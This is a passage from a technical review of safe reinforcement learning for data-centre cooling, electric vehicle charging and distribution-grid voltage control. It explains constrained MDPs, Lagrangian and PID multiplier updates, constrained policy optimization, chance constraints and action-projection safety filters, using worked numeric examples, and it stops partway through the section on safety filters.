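# Safe reinforcement learning for data-centre cooling, electric vehicle charging and voltage regulation

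## The three control tasks and the limits that define safety

Reinforcement learning (RL) is machine learning in which a program learns a control rule from the rewards that follow its actions. In safe RL, the program should earn as much reward as it can while keeping the equipment within set limits during learning, in service, or both. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, date the first definition of the term to 2015. Researchers have applied safe RL to data-centre cooling, electric vehicle charging and voltage regulation on local electricity grids. In all three tasks, a computer chooses settings every few minutes or faster. Good choices save energy or money, but a bad one can overheat servers, overload a transformer or push customers' voltage out of its permitted range.

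The three tasks are nearly the same mathematically but differ a good deal physically, and the physical differences determine how much harm breaching a limit does and how much time there is to correct it.

### State, action, reward and policy

A chiller plant makes cold water for cooling a large building. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, worked with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, to put a learned controller on two such plants. The *state* is the information the controller has at a given moment, here 50 readings such as temperatures, water flow rates and whether each machine is on. The *action* is what it can change, here 12 values that cover target temperatures, other targets and on/off switches. The *reward* is a score for each step, here the negative of the energy the plant consumes in five minutes,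 so using less energy gives a higher score. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action.

Some actions have effects that outlast the five-minute step, so a policy that minimised only the next step's energy use would perform poorly. In these plants a change of water flow takes effect within about five minutes, whereas the order in which the chillers start and stop can change only every few weeks. RL therefore aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ (a number just below 1) that makes later rewards count slightly less. Many learning methods alternate between estimating from experience how much reward follows each action in each state and shifting the policy towards the actions with higher estimates.

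To get that experience, a learner has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* that such random trials could be extremely dangerous on a live grid, so power-system researchers generally train their controllers in simulators.

The standard way to write safety into the problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Alongside the reward, every step produces a safety cost, a number that records how far the step breaks a limit. The policy should collect as much reward as possible while the expected total of the cost stays under a budget. In the form that Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, gives, the problem is

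maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξ

where π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c the safety cost and ξ the budget. E stands for the average over whatever chance can vary, such as the weather or the arrival of cars.

The safety cost measures something concrete in each task. For a transformer, it can be the energy carried above the limit. A unit with a 42 kW limit that carries 46 kW for a quarter of an hour adds 1 kWh. For voltage, it can be the distance outside the permitted band. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated data-centre microgrid with three separate costs, for overheated server zones, power imbalance and unfinished computing work. Because the costs are kept separate from the reward, the designer does not have to guess in advance how many kilowatt-hours of savings one degree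 of overheating is worth. The usual methods either give the cost an adjustable weight or correct each action before it reaches the equipment.

The formula constrains a total, averaged over many possible days. A budget of ten degree-minutes above a temperature limit therefore allows an excess of one degree for ten minutes or ten degrees for one minute. An operator might accept the first but not the second.

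### Cooling a data centre

Servers turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, and the cooling system must carry that heat outdoors. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical layout. Racks of servers stand in rows between alternating cold and hot aisles, usually with a barrier that stops the air from mixing. Cold air enters the servers on one side and leaves hot on the other. Air-handling units draw in the hot air, pass it over coils of cold water and blow it back into the cold aisle. The warmed water returns to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a second water loop. This loop runs to a cooling tower outside, where evaporation releases the heat to the atmosphere. In cold weather, some plants can leave the chiller's compressor off.

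Control of this chain has two levels, local-loop and supervisory, as described in ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers. A local loop adjusts a valve, damper or fan to hold one setpoint, or target value. Supervisory control selects the setpoints and which machines run. The main setpoints are the temperature of the air leaving the air-handling units, the temperature of the chilled water, the pressure difference that drives it round its loop, and the temperature of the water coming back from the cooling tower. These setpoints interact. For example, Luo and colleagues found that their controller set the tower water colder than the old rules did, which increased fan power at the tower but reduced chiller power by more.

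The usual local controller is a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) loop, which computes its output from the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error changes. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) uses as its baseline a PID loop that compares the return air temperature with its setpoint and adjusts the supply air accordingly. The loop reacts to errors and makes no forecast. Lazic and colleagues report that each air-handling unit in their data centre had its own hand-tuned PID loop. Because the loops worked independently, some units could settle into doing little while others ran at full capacity, and supervisory software rebalanced them by rules of thumb.

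Engineers usually leave a margin when they tune such loops, so a learned controller can be worthwhile if it operates closer to the limit. Heat Pumping Technologies' *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* puts cooling and air conditioning at about 38% of a data centre's energy use, so cooling efficiency matters.

A learned controller can operate at either level. Lazic and colleagues built one that sets fan speeds and valve openings directly every 30 seconds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a supervisory controller at the Trane plants, which recommends setpoints for the existing controllers to track and returns control to the plant's rule-based Sequence of Operations when none of its available actions is safe. Supervisory control leaves the local loops and their protections in place, so the equipment's own limits still apply if a setpoint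 is wrong.

The safety limit for cooling applies to the temperature of the air entering the servers. ASHRAE (2017) specifies the air temperature at the inlet and treats the outlet temperature as irrelevant to the computing equipment. The simulation model in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Carbon-Aware AI Data Centers* (2026) likewise caps the inlet temperature of every rack. It puts no separate cap on the outlet temperature, since inlet temperature and server power together determine it.

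ASHRAE publishes two temperature ranges. *Thermal Performance Evaluation of a Data Center Cooling System under Fault Conditions* gives the recommended range, which ASHRAE considers best for reliability and power consumption, as 18–27°C. The allowable range is wider, and equipment should still work properly within it. Its upper end depends on the class of hardware. Electronics Cooling gives 32°C for class A1 and 35°C for class A2. These two classes cover most data-centre hardware, according to TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines*.

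Servers can overheat within minutes if cooling stops entirely. Mission Critical's *Maintaining Cooling in a Hot Crisis* reports an older study by Opengate Data Systems in which servers drawing 5 kW per cabinet shut down from heat within three minutes of a power outage, and those drawing 10 kW per cabinet in less than one. According to TechTarget, pumps on backup power and a store of chilled water can add several minutes. Uptime Institute (2023), which surveys data-centre operators, describes cooling failures as tolerable for minutes rather than seconds. It also found that half of the outages with a real impact cost more than $100,000.

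These figures are for a total loss of cooling, and a badly chosen setpoint warms a room more slowly. But a supervisory controller that acts every five minutes cannot protect a dense server room from a failed pump, so that protection has to come from the local control loops, alarms and backup power.

### Charging electric vehicles

A charging site has many ports, each feeding one car, and usually too little electrical capacity to run them all at once. *Adaptive Charging Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a garage at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) where one 150 kVA transformer supplies 54 ports of 6.7 kW each. At full power, the ports would together draw about 2.4 times what the transformer can carry. The controller's action is the current that each port offers its car.

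Capacity also varies where the transformer serves other customers. The room left for charging is the transformer's rating minus the load of nearby households, and it shrinks further when the grid operator calls for lower demand. *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging* (Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2026) studies charging operators in this position, using a simulated district with up to 600 ports. The charging operator buys electricity a day ahead and must then follow the purchased profile. The reward depends on how closely it does so, and the constraints cover transformer overload and the service drivers receive.

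Charging is difficult to control because the controller often lacks reliable information about when each car will leave and how much energy it needs by then. Caltech's drivers enter both in a phone app, often wrongly. *A Deployable Online Optimization Framework for EV Smart Charging* (2022) cites average errors of 18.6% for departure times and 26.9% for energy requests in a working system. Public operators may not have even these estimates, so Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues' controller does not use departure times or battery levels. It uses the status of each port, the energy delivered and the time elapsed since the car plugged in, the transformer limit in force and the rest of the load on the transformer.

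The controller also cannot set the charging current exactly. At ordinary (level-2) ports, the port's signal sets only a maximum current, and the car may draw less, for example when its battery is nearly full. The site cannot read the battery level through the signalling standard, and some of Caltech's ports accept only five settings.

Physical safety depends on the wiring as well as on total power. Garages have a three-phase supply, and in one Caltech garage 26 of the controlled stations are connected across one pair of phases, while the other two pairs have 14 each. Lee and colleagues therefore limit the current through each part of the network. A simulator that checked only total power could accept a schedule that overloads one phase. In the model of Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues, the hardware enforces the current limits of ports and stations but not of the transformer, so no later safeguard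 prevents the controller from overloading the transformer.

The other limit is the driver's need for charge, which is a softer limit. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues divide each car's battery level at departure by the expected level, cap the ratio at 1 and average it over the fleet. An average of 0.97 could mean that every car left with 97% of its expected level, or that six in a hundred left with half and the rest reached theirs, so they also report results per vehicle.

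Two simple rules serve as conventional controllers. One charges every car as fast as possible, and the other, Round-Robin, gives the cars power in turn. Caltech uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short time ahead with an explicit model, applies the first step of the plan, then plans again. Caltech's controller computes a new schedule whenever a car arrives or leaves or a driver changes a request, and otherwise about every five minutes.

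### Regulating voltage on a distribution grid

Distribution grids carry electricity from a substation to homes and businesses along lines known as feeders. Voltage on a feeder is normally highest near the substation and falls with distance, because current loses voltage as it passes through the line. Rooftop solar panels can reverse this. When they produce more than the neighbourhood consumes, the surplus flows back towards the substation, and voltage then rises with distance. To a good approximation, the far end of a stretch of line sits above the near end by

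ΔV ≈ (R·P + X·Q) / V

where R and X are the line's resistance and reactance, P is the active power sent back towards the substation and Q is the reactive power sent back with it. Reactive power is the part of the flow that swings to and fro in each cycle and does no net work. On a sunny noon P is positive and the voltage climbs. On a winter evening P is negative and the voltage sags.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses the usual voltage tolerance of 5% either way, or 0.95 to 1.05 per unit (p.u., a fraction of nominal voltage). Grid operators have several tools to keep voltage within this range. A tap changer alters a transformer's winding ratio, which shifts the voltage of everything beyond it. A capacitor bank raises voltage by supplying reactive power. Both are usually at the substation, and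 Wang and colleagues observe that they may have little effect at the far end of the line. Inverters, which convert the output of solar panels for the grid, are already installed there. An inverter that absorbs reactive power makes Q negative and lowers the local voltage.

An inverter has the least capacity for reactive power when the need is greatest. If its total capacity is s and it is delivering active power p, it has at most √(s² − p²) left for reactive power. An inverter sized to match the panels' peak output therefore has none left in full sun. Wang and colleagues assume inverters 20% larger than that peak, which leaves about 66% of peak output available as reactive power at noon.

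The conventional inverter controller is droop control, a fixed piecewise-linear rule that sets reactive power from the voltage at the inverter's own connection. It needs no communication, but it ignores the rest of the feeder. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the problem as both local and global, because an inverter can correct its own voltage but every correction also shifts its neighbours' voltage. The alternative is optimal power flow, a central calculation that finds the settings with the lowest losses within all the limits. It depends on an accurate model of the grid and takes time to solve. Wang and colleagues hope that RL can overcome the limitations of both methods. In their simulated networks, 6, 22 or 38 inverters act every three minutes, each with measurements of load, solar output and voltage from its own region.

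### The tasks side by side

The numbers in this table come from particular systems, so they indicate scale and are not fixed properties of the task.

| | Cooling | Charging | Voltage regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 30 seconds for fans and valves in Lazic and colleagues; 5 minutes for setpoints in Luo and colleagues | About 5 minutes at Caltech, sooner when a car arrives or leaves | 3 minutes in Wang and colleagues |
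| Number of actions | Two per air-handling unit, with dozens of units; 12 for a chiller plant | One per port: 54 on one Caltech transformer, up to 600 in Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues | One per inverter: 6, 22 or 38 |
| What the controller observes | Temperatures, air pressure, water flow, equipment status | Port status, energy delivered, transformer limit, other load; departure time and battery level often missing | Load, solar output and voltage in the region |
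| Limit | Air temperature at the server inlet | Current or power through transformer and wiring; driver's energy need | 0.95–1.05 p.u. at every connection point |
| What a breach damages | Server performance and hardware; service, if servers shut down | Transformer life; drivers' onward journeys | Customers' equipment; compliance with the grid standard |
| How fast | One to several minutes after a total loss of cooling; slower after a poor setpoint | Gradually, as the transformer heats up | Voltage moves almost at once; harm depends on the size and length of the excursion |
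| Conventional controller | PID loops under a rule-based supervisory layer | Fast-as-possible or Round-Robin rules; MPC at some sites | Droop control; optimal power flow |

### Hard and soft limits

A controller may never break a hard limit, but it may breach a soft one if the breach is small, brief or rare enough. Jin further sorts limits by whether they apply at every step or only to a total over time, and whether they must hold with certainty or only on average. The thermal loading of equipment is Jin's example of a limit on an average total, since a cool spell can make up for a hot one. Grid frequency, by contrast, must stay in range with certainty at every step.

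Limiting a quantity's average can also keep the quantity itself below a limit with high probability. If the quantity is never negative and its average is at most 1/κ of the limit, then by Markov's inequality the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 1/κ. Guaranteeing at most a 1% chance this way requires keeping the average to a hundredth of the limit, which leaves the controller little room for savings.

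Transformers have a tolerant limit. Overload heats the windings and ages the unit, but the industry's loading guides permit short, moderate overloads, depending on how warm the transformer already is. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues measure the energy above the limit and do not model temperature or ageing. They acknowledge that this is only a proxy for thermal stress, since a slight overload through a cold night and a sharp one on a hot afternoon can give the same total. They also set the budget for average overload at zero, which is stricter than the guides. Because overload cannot be negative, its average can be zero only if it never happens, so the averaged limit is absolute in theory, although a trained policy meets it only approximately.

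In cooling, operators commonly treat the recommended temperature range as a soft limit. ASHRAE (2020) removed a clause from one of its standards that had required mechanically cooled data centres to stay within the range for more than 8,460 of the year's 8,760 hours, noting that many run outside it for more than 300 hours a year. Operators have much more reason to treat the top of the allowable range as a hard limit.

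Voltage limits are harder to classify, and specialists disagree about how strict they are. Jin lists voltage among the limits that tolerate occasional deviations, but then groups voltage regulation with frequency at the strictest end of a scale of applications. Su and colleagues class certain voltage limits as hard and the voltage at certain other points as soft. Wang and colleagues hold that voltage control has a fairly large tolerance and that its failures have mild consequences. The size of the excursion probably explains much of this disagreement, since 1.051 p.u. for three minutes is a different event from 1.10 p.u. for an afternoon. A benchmark that records only whether the voltage left the band counts each as one violation.

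Su and colleagues add that most power-system limits must hold at every instant, and that some researchers recast them as limits on a total partly because this simplifies the problem. A controller that stays within its CMDP budget may therefore have solved an easier problem than its operator's.

Whether a limit is hard or soft can also depend on how early the controller can check it. Luo and colleagues worked with 59 limits on actions and 24 on observations. They required that the controller never break a limit on an action, such as the lowest setpoint a chiller may receive, because these are easy to check before the command is sent. Checking a limit on an observation, such as a water temperature, requires predicting what the plant will do next. Because that prediction can be wrong, they allowed small breaches of these limits. The limits were also difficult to write down. Facility managers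 could tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation beforehand, and some combinations of their rules left the controller with no permitted action.

### Why researchers use these tasks as tests

Much of the appeal of these tasks is that safety breaches are easy to measure. Ordinary sensors record temperature, current and voltage, so research groups can compare breaches numerically. Luo and colleagues also cite energy use as a natural reward, the data that building-management systems already collect, and decisions whose effects last long enough to need planning. They hope to avoid building and maintaining a detailed physical model of every site, as MPC requires. Lazic and colleagues were drawn to cooling because it is a complex system with serious safety limits, and because its existing controllers are simple, conservative and hand-tuned,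 so a better one could save money.

Researchers also study these tasks because they can tolerate occasional breaches. Wang and colleagues chose voltage control partly because they consider it less sensitive to reliability than other grid problems, and so a sensible place to start. Su and colleagues find that real-world safe RL experiments are rare and come mainly from low-risk settings such as building energy management. Success in such settings is weaker evidence that safe RL will work in tasks where a single breach is unacceptable.

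In each task, the learned policy can be judged against the incumbent controller, but the comparison is fair only if that controller has been properly tuned. Luo and colleagues had the old rules at their plants improved before comparing them with the learned policy. Wang and colleagues caution that the droop settings in their comparison may not have been the best available.

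## Theory of limits that hold on average

### Fixed penalties

The simplest way to build a limit into training is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The policy then maximises the expected total of r − w·c, where r is the reward, c is the safety cost and w is a weight the designer chooses once. Any ordinary RL method can solve this problem. In *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that almost all RL controllers for homes and buildings handle their limits this way.

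The weight w is hard to choose. Suppose a charging operator earns €0.30 for each kWh it delivers, and the safety cost is the energy carried above the transformer's limit. With a weight of 0.20, each kWh of overload brings in a net €0.10, so the best policy overloads the transformer whenever enough cars are waiting. With a weight of 0.40, each kWh of overload loses €0.10, so the best policy never overloads it. No weight makes the best policy use a small allowance of overload and then stop, and the weight at which it switches from one behaviour to the other changes with the price of electricity.

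Experiments show similar jumps. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a narrower zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred massive penalties. With a weight of 5, it avoided them but never learned to earn any reward. Yuan and colleagues trained a fixed-penalty controller for a house with a heat pump and an electric car five times, changing only the random seed. One of the five controllers missed the car's charging target every day, and the other four broke the limits on room temperature.

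### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Lagrangian methods replace the fixed weight with one that adjusts during training. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total safety cost and ξ for the budget. The Lagrangian of the CMDP is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − ξ),  with λ ≥ 0

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If a policy is over budget, raising λ lowers L without limit. If it is within budget, the lowest value L can take is R(π), at λ = 0. Finding the policy with the highest worst-case L over all λ is therefore the same as solving the original problem.

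The practical step is to reverse the order, first finding the best policy for each λ and then finding the λ that makes the result smallest. For a given λ, the term λξ is constant, so finding the policy is ordinary RL with the reward r − λc. Reversing the order could in principle change the answer, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that it does not if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that at least one policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the budget.

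The slope of L with respect to λ is −(C(π) − ξ), so moving downhill gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + K (C(π) − ξ))

with a step size K. Take a budget of 0.05 kWh of overload a day, K = 2 and a starting multiplier of 0. If three successive batches of simulated days average 0.65, 0.25 and 0.01 kWh, the updates are

- 0 + 2 × (0.65 − 0.05) = 1.20
- 1.20 + 2 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 1.60
- 1.60 + 2 × (0.01 − 0.05) = 1.52

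If the reward is in euros, the price of overload is now €1.52 per kWh. The price rose quickly but can fall only slowly, because overload can exceed the budget by any amount but can fall below it by at most 0.05 kWh. Each update can lower the price by at most €0.10 per kWh, so reversing the first two updates would take 16 updates without any overload. Until then, the policy may be more cautious than the budget requires.

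In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), learned multipliers gave the lowest violation rate, while fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 led to high violation costs. The main benefit of learning the multipliers may be that the designer no longer has to search for a weight. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues found that fixed weights could do as well as learned ones in electric vehicle charging, but only after a separate search for each site.

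### Why the price oscillates

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that this update is the integral term of a PID controller, the same kind of controller that holds a setpoint in a cooling plant. The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it keeps rising while the cost is over budget, even if the cost is falling fast.

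A toy model shows the effect. The budget is 10 kWh of overload a month, and overload stays level from one monthly update to the next when the penalty weight is 5. Each unit above 5 cuts the next month's overload by 1 kWh, and each unit below adds 1 kWh. The integral gain is 1. The two right-hand columns show the results with an added proportional term equal to half the current excess over the budget.

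| Update | Overload (kWh), integral only | Price | Overload (kWh), proportional term added | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| 1 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 9.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 10.6 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 14 | 5 | 10.4 | 5.5 |

With the integral term alone, overload is back at the budget by update 2, but the Lagrange multiplier is still 9 and pushes overload down to 6. The multiplier then drops sharply, overload returns to 14 and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The multiplier lags overload by one update, which is a sixth of a cycle in this coarse model. In their training curves, Stooke and colleagues saw a lag of a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, which is characteristic of badly tuned integral control. Adding the proportional term makes the swings die away, because that term shrinks as soon as overload does.

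Their full rule is

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D)

where Δ is the current excess C(π) − ξ, I is the running sum of excesses (never below zero), and D is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The derivative term K_D·D can raise the price while the cost is still within budget but climbing, so it can act before a breach.

The authors explain the damping with a simplified problem in continuous time, in which the policy's parameters x obey

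ẍ + (A + β ∇g ∇gᵀ) ẋ + α g ∇g = 0

Here g is the excess, α and β are the integral and proportional gains, and A describes the curvature of the Lagrangian. The equation has the same form as that of a spring with friction, with the bracket as the friction term. Without the proportional term, the friction comes from A alone and may be too weak. The added term β∇g∇gᵀ is never negative, so it cannot reduce the friction.

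Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The integral-only update overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept the reward high. A larger integral gain also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the final reward fell.

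The PID version has more gains to tune (*CSPO*, 2026), and *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and a plain Lagrangian method in its own tests, even after considerable tuning. Part of the trouble is that L is linear in λ, so the exact best multiplier for a fixed policy is zero if the policy is under budget and the largest permitted value if it is over. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) points this out and adds a curved term to L so that the multiplier changes smoothly.

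### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues' method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), does not carry a price from one update to the next. Starting from the current policy πₖ, it looks for the best nearby policy whose predicted cost meets the budget:

maximise over π: E[ A(s, a) ]
subject to  C(πₖ) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ ξ  and  D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

The advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward an action leads to than the current policy's usual behaviour in that state, and A_C is the same quantity for the safety cost. D measures how differently the new and current policies act on average, and the policies within distance δ of the current one form the trust region. The region has to be small because the predictions use the states that the current policy visited. A policy that acts very differently will reach other states, where the predictions may be wrong.

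When the policy is a neural network, CPO solves an approximate version of this problem, then shortens the step until estimates from sampled data satisfy the constraints. If the approximate problem has no solution, CPO takes a recovery step that aims only to reduce the constraint cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove that if each update solves the stated problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ ξ + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

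where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The guarantee is therefore that an update will not exceed the budget by more than a known amount, and that amount can be large. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 kWh, it is 140 kWh. Bringing it down to 1 kWh would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, and training would hardly move. The authors acknowledge that a step with a full guarantee would be too small to be practical. They recommend a safety factor, and in most of their experiments they add to the safety cost a predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

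CPO did much better in its original tests than the bound guarantees. On simulated robots, it held the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method with the integral-only update often overshot or overcorrected. But Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

### One bad day in a hundred

The Lagrangian methods and CPO control C(π), which is an average. Suppose a charging site has no overload for 99 days and 3 kWh of overload on the hundredth. The mean is 0.03 kWh a day, so the site meets a budget of 0.05. On a transformer with a 42 kW limit, those 3 kWh could come from drawing 54 kW for a quarter of an hour, an overload of 29%.

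With K = 2, the update lowers the multiplier on overload by 0.04 after this record, because the site is under budget. The budget would also allow an overload of 5 kWh on one day in a hundred, or 50 kWh on one day in a thousand. In general, the average over the worst fraction q of days can be as high as the mean over all days divided by q. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses this bound.

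Rare breaches are also hard to learn from. If one day in a hundred is bad, a batch of 30 simulated days contains no bad day about 74% of the time, and each such batch lowers the penalty weight on breaches. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) notes that feedback becomes sparser as violations become rarer. It adds that an expected cost does not directly show whether a state that is safe now will lead to a breach later.

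Discounting can also hide a breach. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a 3 kWh overload at 6 p.m. adds only 0.34 kWh to a discounted total that starts at midnight. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by constraining the undiscounted total.

The gap between the mean and the worst cases also appears in experiments. *Saute RL* reports that, during training on a simulated driving task, the PID Lagrangian method had a lower mean safety cost than a learner with no safety constraint (13.7 against 19.9) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 68). *SHAPO* (2026) likewise found that its baseline methods reduced the average cost but left a heavy tail of bad episodes. These results come from robot tasks, so they are weak evidence of how large the tail would be at a charging site or in a cooling plant.

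### A budget of exactly zero

An operator could set the budget to zero, which in theory forbids overload altogether. But no policy can have an expected overload below zero, so Slater's condition, which requires a strictly feasible policy, would fail.

The condition matters because it puts a ceiling on the multiplier. Let π̄ be a policy whose expected cost is below the budget by a margin m, and let R* be the best reward achievable within the budget. At the optimal multiplier λ*, no policy has a Lagrangian above R*. For π̄ this means R(π̄) + λ*m ≤ R*, and so

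λ* ≤ (R* − R(π̄)) / m

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) derives the same bound on λ*. Suppose that never charging any car avoids all overload but earns €40 a day less than the best policy. With an overload budget of 0.05 kWh a day, λ* is at most €800 per kWh. With a budget of 0.005 kWh, the ceiling rises to €8,000 per kWh, and with a budget of zero there is no ceiling.

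The update formula leads to the same conclusion. With a zero budget, each batch adds K times the measured overload to the multiplier. The overload is never negative, so the multiplier can never decrease. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues, who train their charging controller this way, note that the multiplier stops growing only when the measured overload is zero. If the controller cannot avoid all overload, the multiplier rises until it reaches whatever cap the designer has set.

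The multiplier may still settle in practice, but its final value reflects how much overload occurred earlier in training, so the designer cannot use it to tell what extra transformer capacity is worth. A small positive tolerance lets the multiplier fall again, although in tests by Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues it then cycled down to zero. CPO also had difficulty with a zero budget. In their larger simulation, every CPO update was a recovery step and the resulting policy did very little charging, which they attribute to their configuration rather than to CPO itself.

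*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls Slater's condition mild in practice, because designers usually know a policy that meets the limit with room to spare. This is reasonable when the budget is positive. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses the spare room to train against a slightly tighter budget, so that learning errors do not push the average over the real budget. A budget of zero cannot be tightened. A designer can instead lower the physical limit used in training, for example to 40 kW for a 42 kW transformer, and allow a small average excess above that. This restores a strictly feasible policy, but the load can still occasionally exceed 42 kW.

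### During training and after it

Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods concern the policy at the end of training. Achiam and colleagues stress that policies earlier in training are not guaranteed to meet the limit. The proofs also tend to assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues infer that many policies may break the limit before the multiplier takes full effect. In *SteinGate* (2026), two standard Lagrangian methods stayed above the cost limit for long stretches of training. CPO offers a guarantee at each update, but it is the loose one described above and holds only when the update is solved exactly.

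Training in a simulator makes these early breaches harmless, but the guarantee then covers only the expected cost averaged over the simulator's weather, car arrivals and equipment. A real site with colder winters or more cars can have a different average, which the theorem does not cover.

The multiplier also usually stops adjusting the policy once training ends, because the operator installs the finished policy as a fixed rule. If overload then becomes more common, the multiplier does not rise in response unless the operator resumes training.

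### Limits on the probability of a breach

A chance constraint limits how often a total exceeds its budget, in place of its average. If Z is the total safety cost over a day or a week, the requirement is

P(Z > ξ) ≤ η

A chance constraint limits how often breaches occur, regardless of their size. With a daily budget of 0.05 kWh, the site with one bad day in a hundred fails at η = 0.5% and passes at η = 5%. It would still pass at η = 5% if the bad day brought 300 kWh instead of 3 kWh.

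It also assumes that the designer knows how likely each kind of day is. Yuan and colleagues therefore require the limit to hold for every probability distribution within a distance ρ of the one they fitted to travel-survey data. Standard Lagrangian training cannot handle this requirement directly, so they replace it with a stricter limit on the average:

E[Z] ≤ ξ − ρL − B/√η

L is the most that Z can change per unit of change in the drivers' behaviour, and B is half the range of Z. Any policy that meets this inequality also meets the chance constraint. The training procedure uses the observed standard deviation in place of B, so the proof is incomplete for distributions other than the fitted one.

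The stricter limit can rule out acceptable policies. The site with one bad day exceeds its budget on only 1% of days, but its standard deviation is about 0.30 kWh. With η = 10%, the last term alone is 0.94 kWh, so the average overload would have to be below zero to meet the limit.

Yuan and colleagues tested how well the trained policy limited missed charging without the separate layer that forces the car to charge in time. They allowed 10% of weeks to exceed the budget for missed charge. With a limit on the average alone, 65.4% of weeks exceeded it. Their full method reduced this to 12.7%, still above the target, while a fixed penalty achieved 6.2%. With the layer switched on, no week exceeded the budget. The results support limiting the tail as well as the average, but they give no reason to think that a chance constraint always beats a well-chosen penalty.

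Another option is to limit the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes, which does take the size of a breach into account. In *Saute RL*'s driving task, a method of this kind had a mean cost of 1.0 and a 99th-percentile cost of 39, and its reward was slightly lower than that of the PID Lagrangian method.

### Where an average limit is enough

Average limits suit equipment that tolerates short excursions. Su and colleagues give storage and load scheduling as examples, where a brief deviation does no harm if the long-term average stays safe, and they extend the argument to some voltage and line limits. A transformer's windings, for example, take time to heat, so its average load over a suitable period can predict harm better than its load at any one instant, and a limit that forbade every momentary excess would waste capacity.

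The averaging period has to match the equipment. A transformer that runs hot one afternoon gets no benefit from 99 cool days earlier in the year. An average over separate days is useful for estimating total wear, but a limit on that average does not protect the transformer on the worst day.

The choice of safety cost also matters. An excess of 0.3 kW for ten hours and one of 12 kW for a quarter of an hour both add up to 3 kWh. If the safety cost is instead the squared excess multiplied by its duration, the longer overload scores 0.9 and the shorter one scores 36. A budget on this new cost discourages peaks much more strongly, and the designer can adopt it without changing the learning method.

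## Theory of correcting actions before they are carried out

A safety filter checks each proposed action against a model before the action reaches the equipment, and replaces any action that fails with a nearby acceptable one. A limit on an average, by contrast, shapes the policy during training but does not check individual actions. The filter can work from the first step of training, when the policy is still close to random. However, the designer has to supply a model that the controller can use while it runs, and an error in that model can invalidate the safety guarantee.

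### The nearest permitted action

The simplest filter is a projection, a step that work on data-centre cooling also calls action rectification. It takes the policy's proposal û and looks for the closest action u that satisfies the predicted limits:

minimise over u: ½ ‖u − û‖²  subject to  G u ≤ h

Each row of G and h gives one limit that is linear in the action. Minimising a squared distance under linear limits is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve in milliseconds on a small system. If the proposed action already meets every limit, the solution leaves it unchanged.

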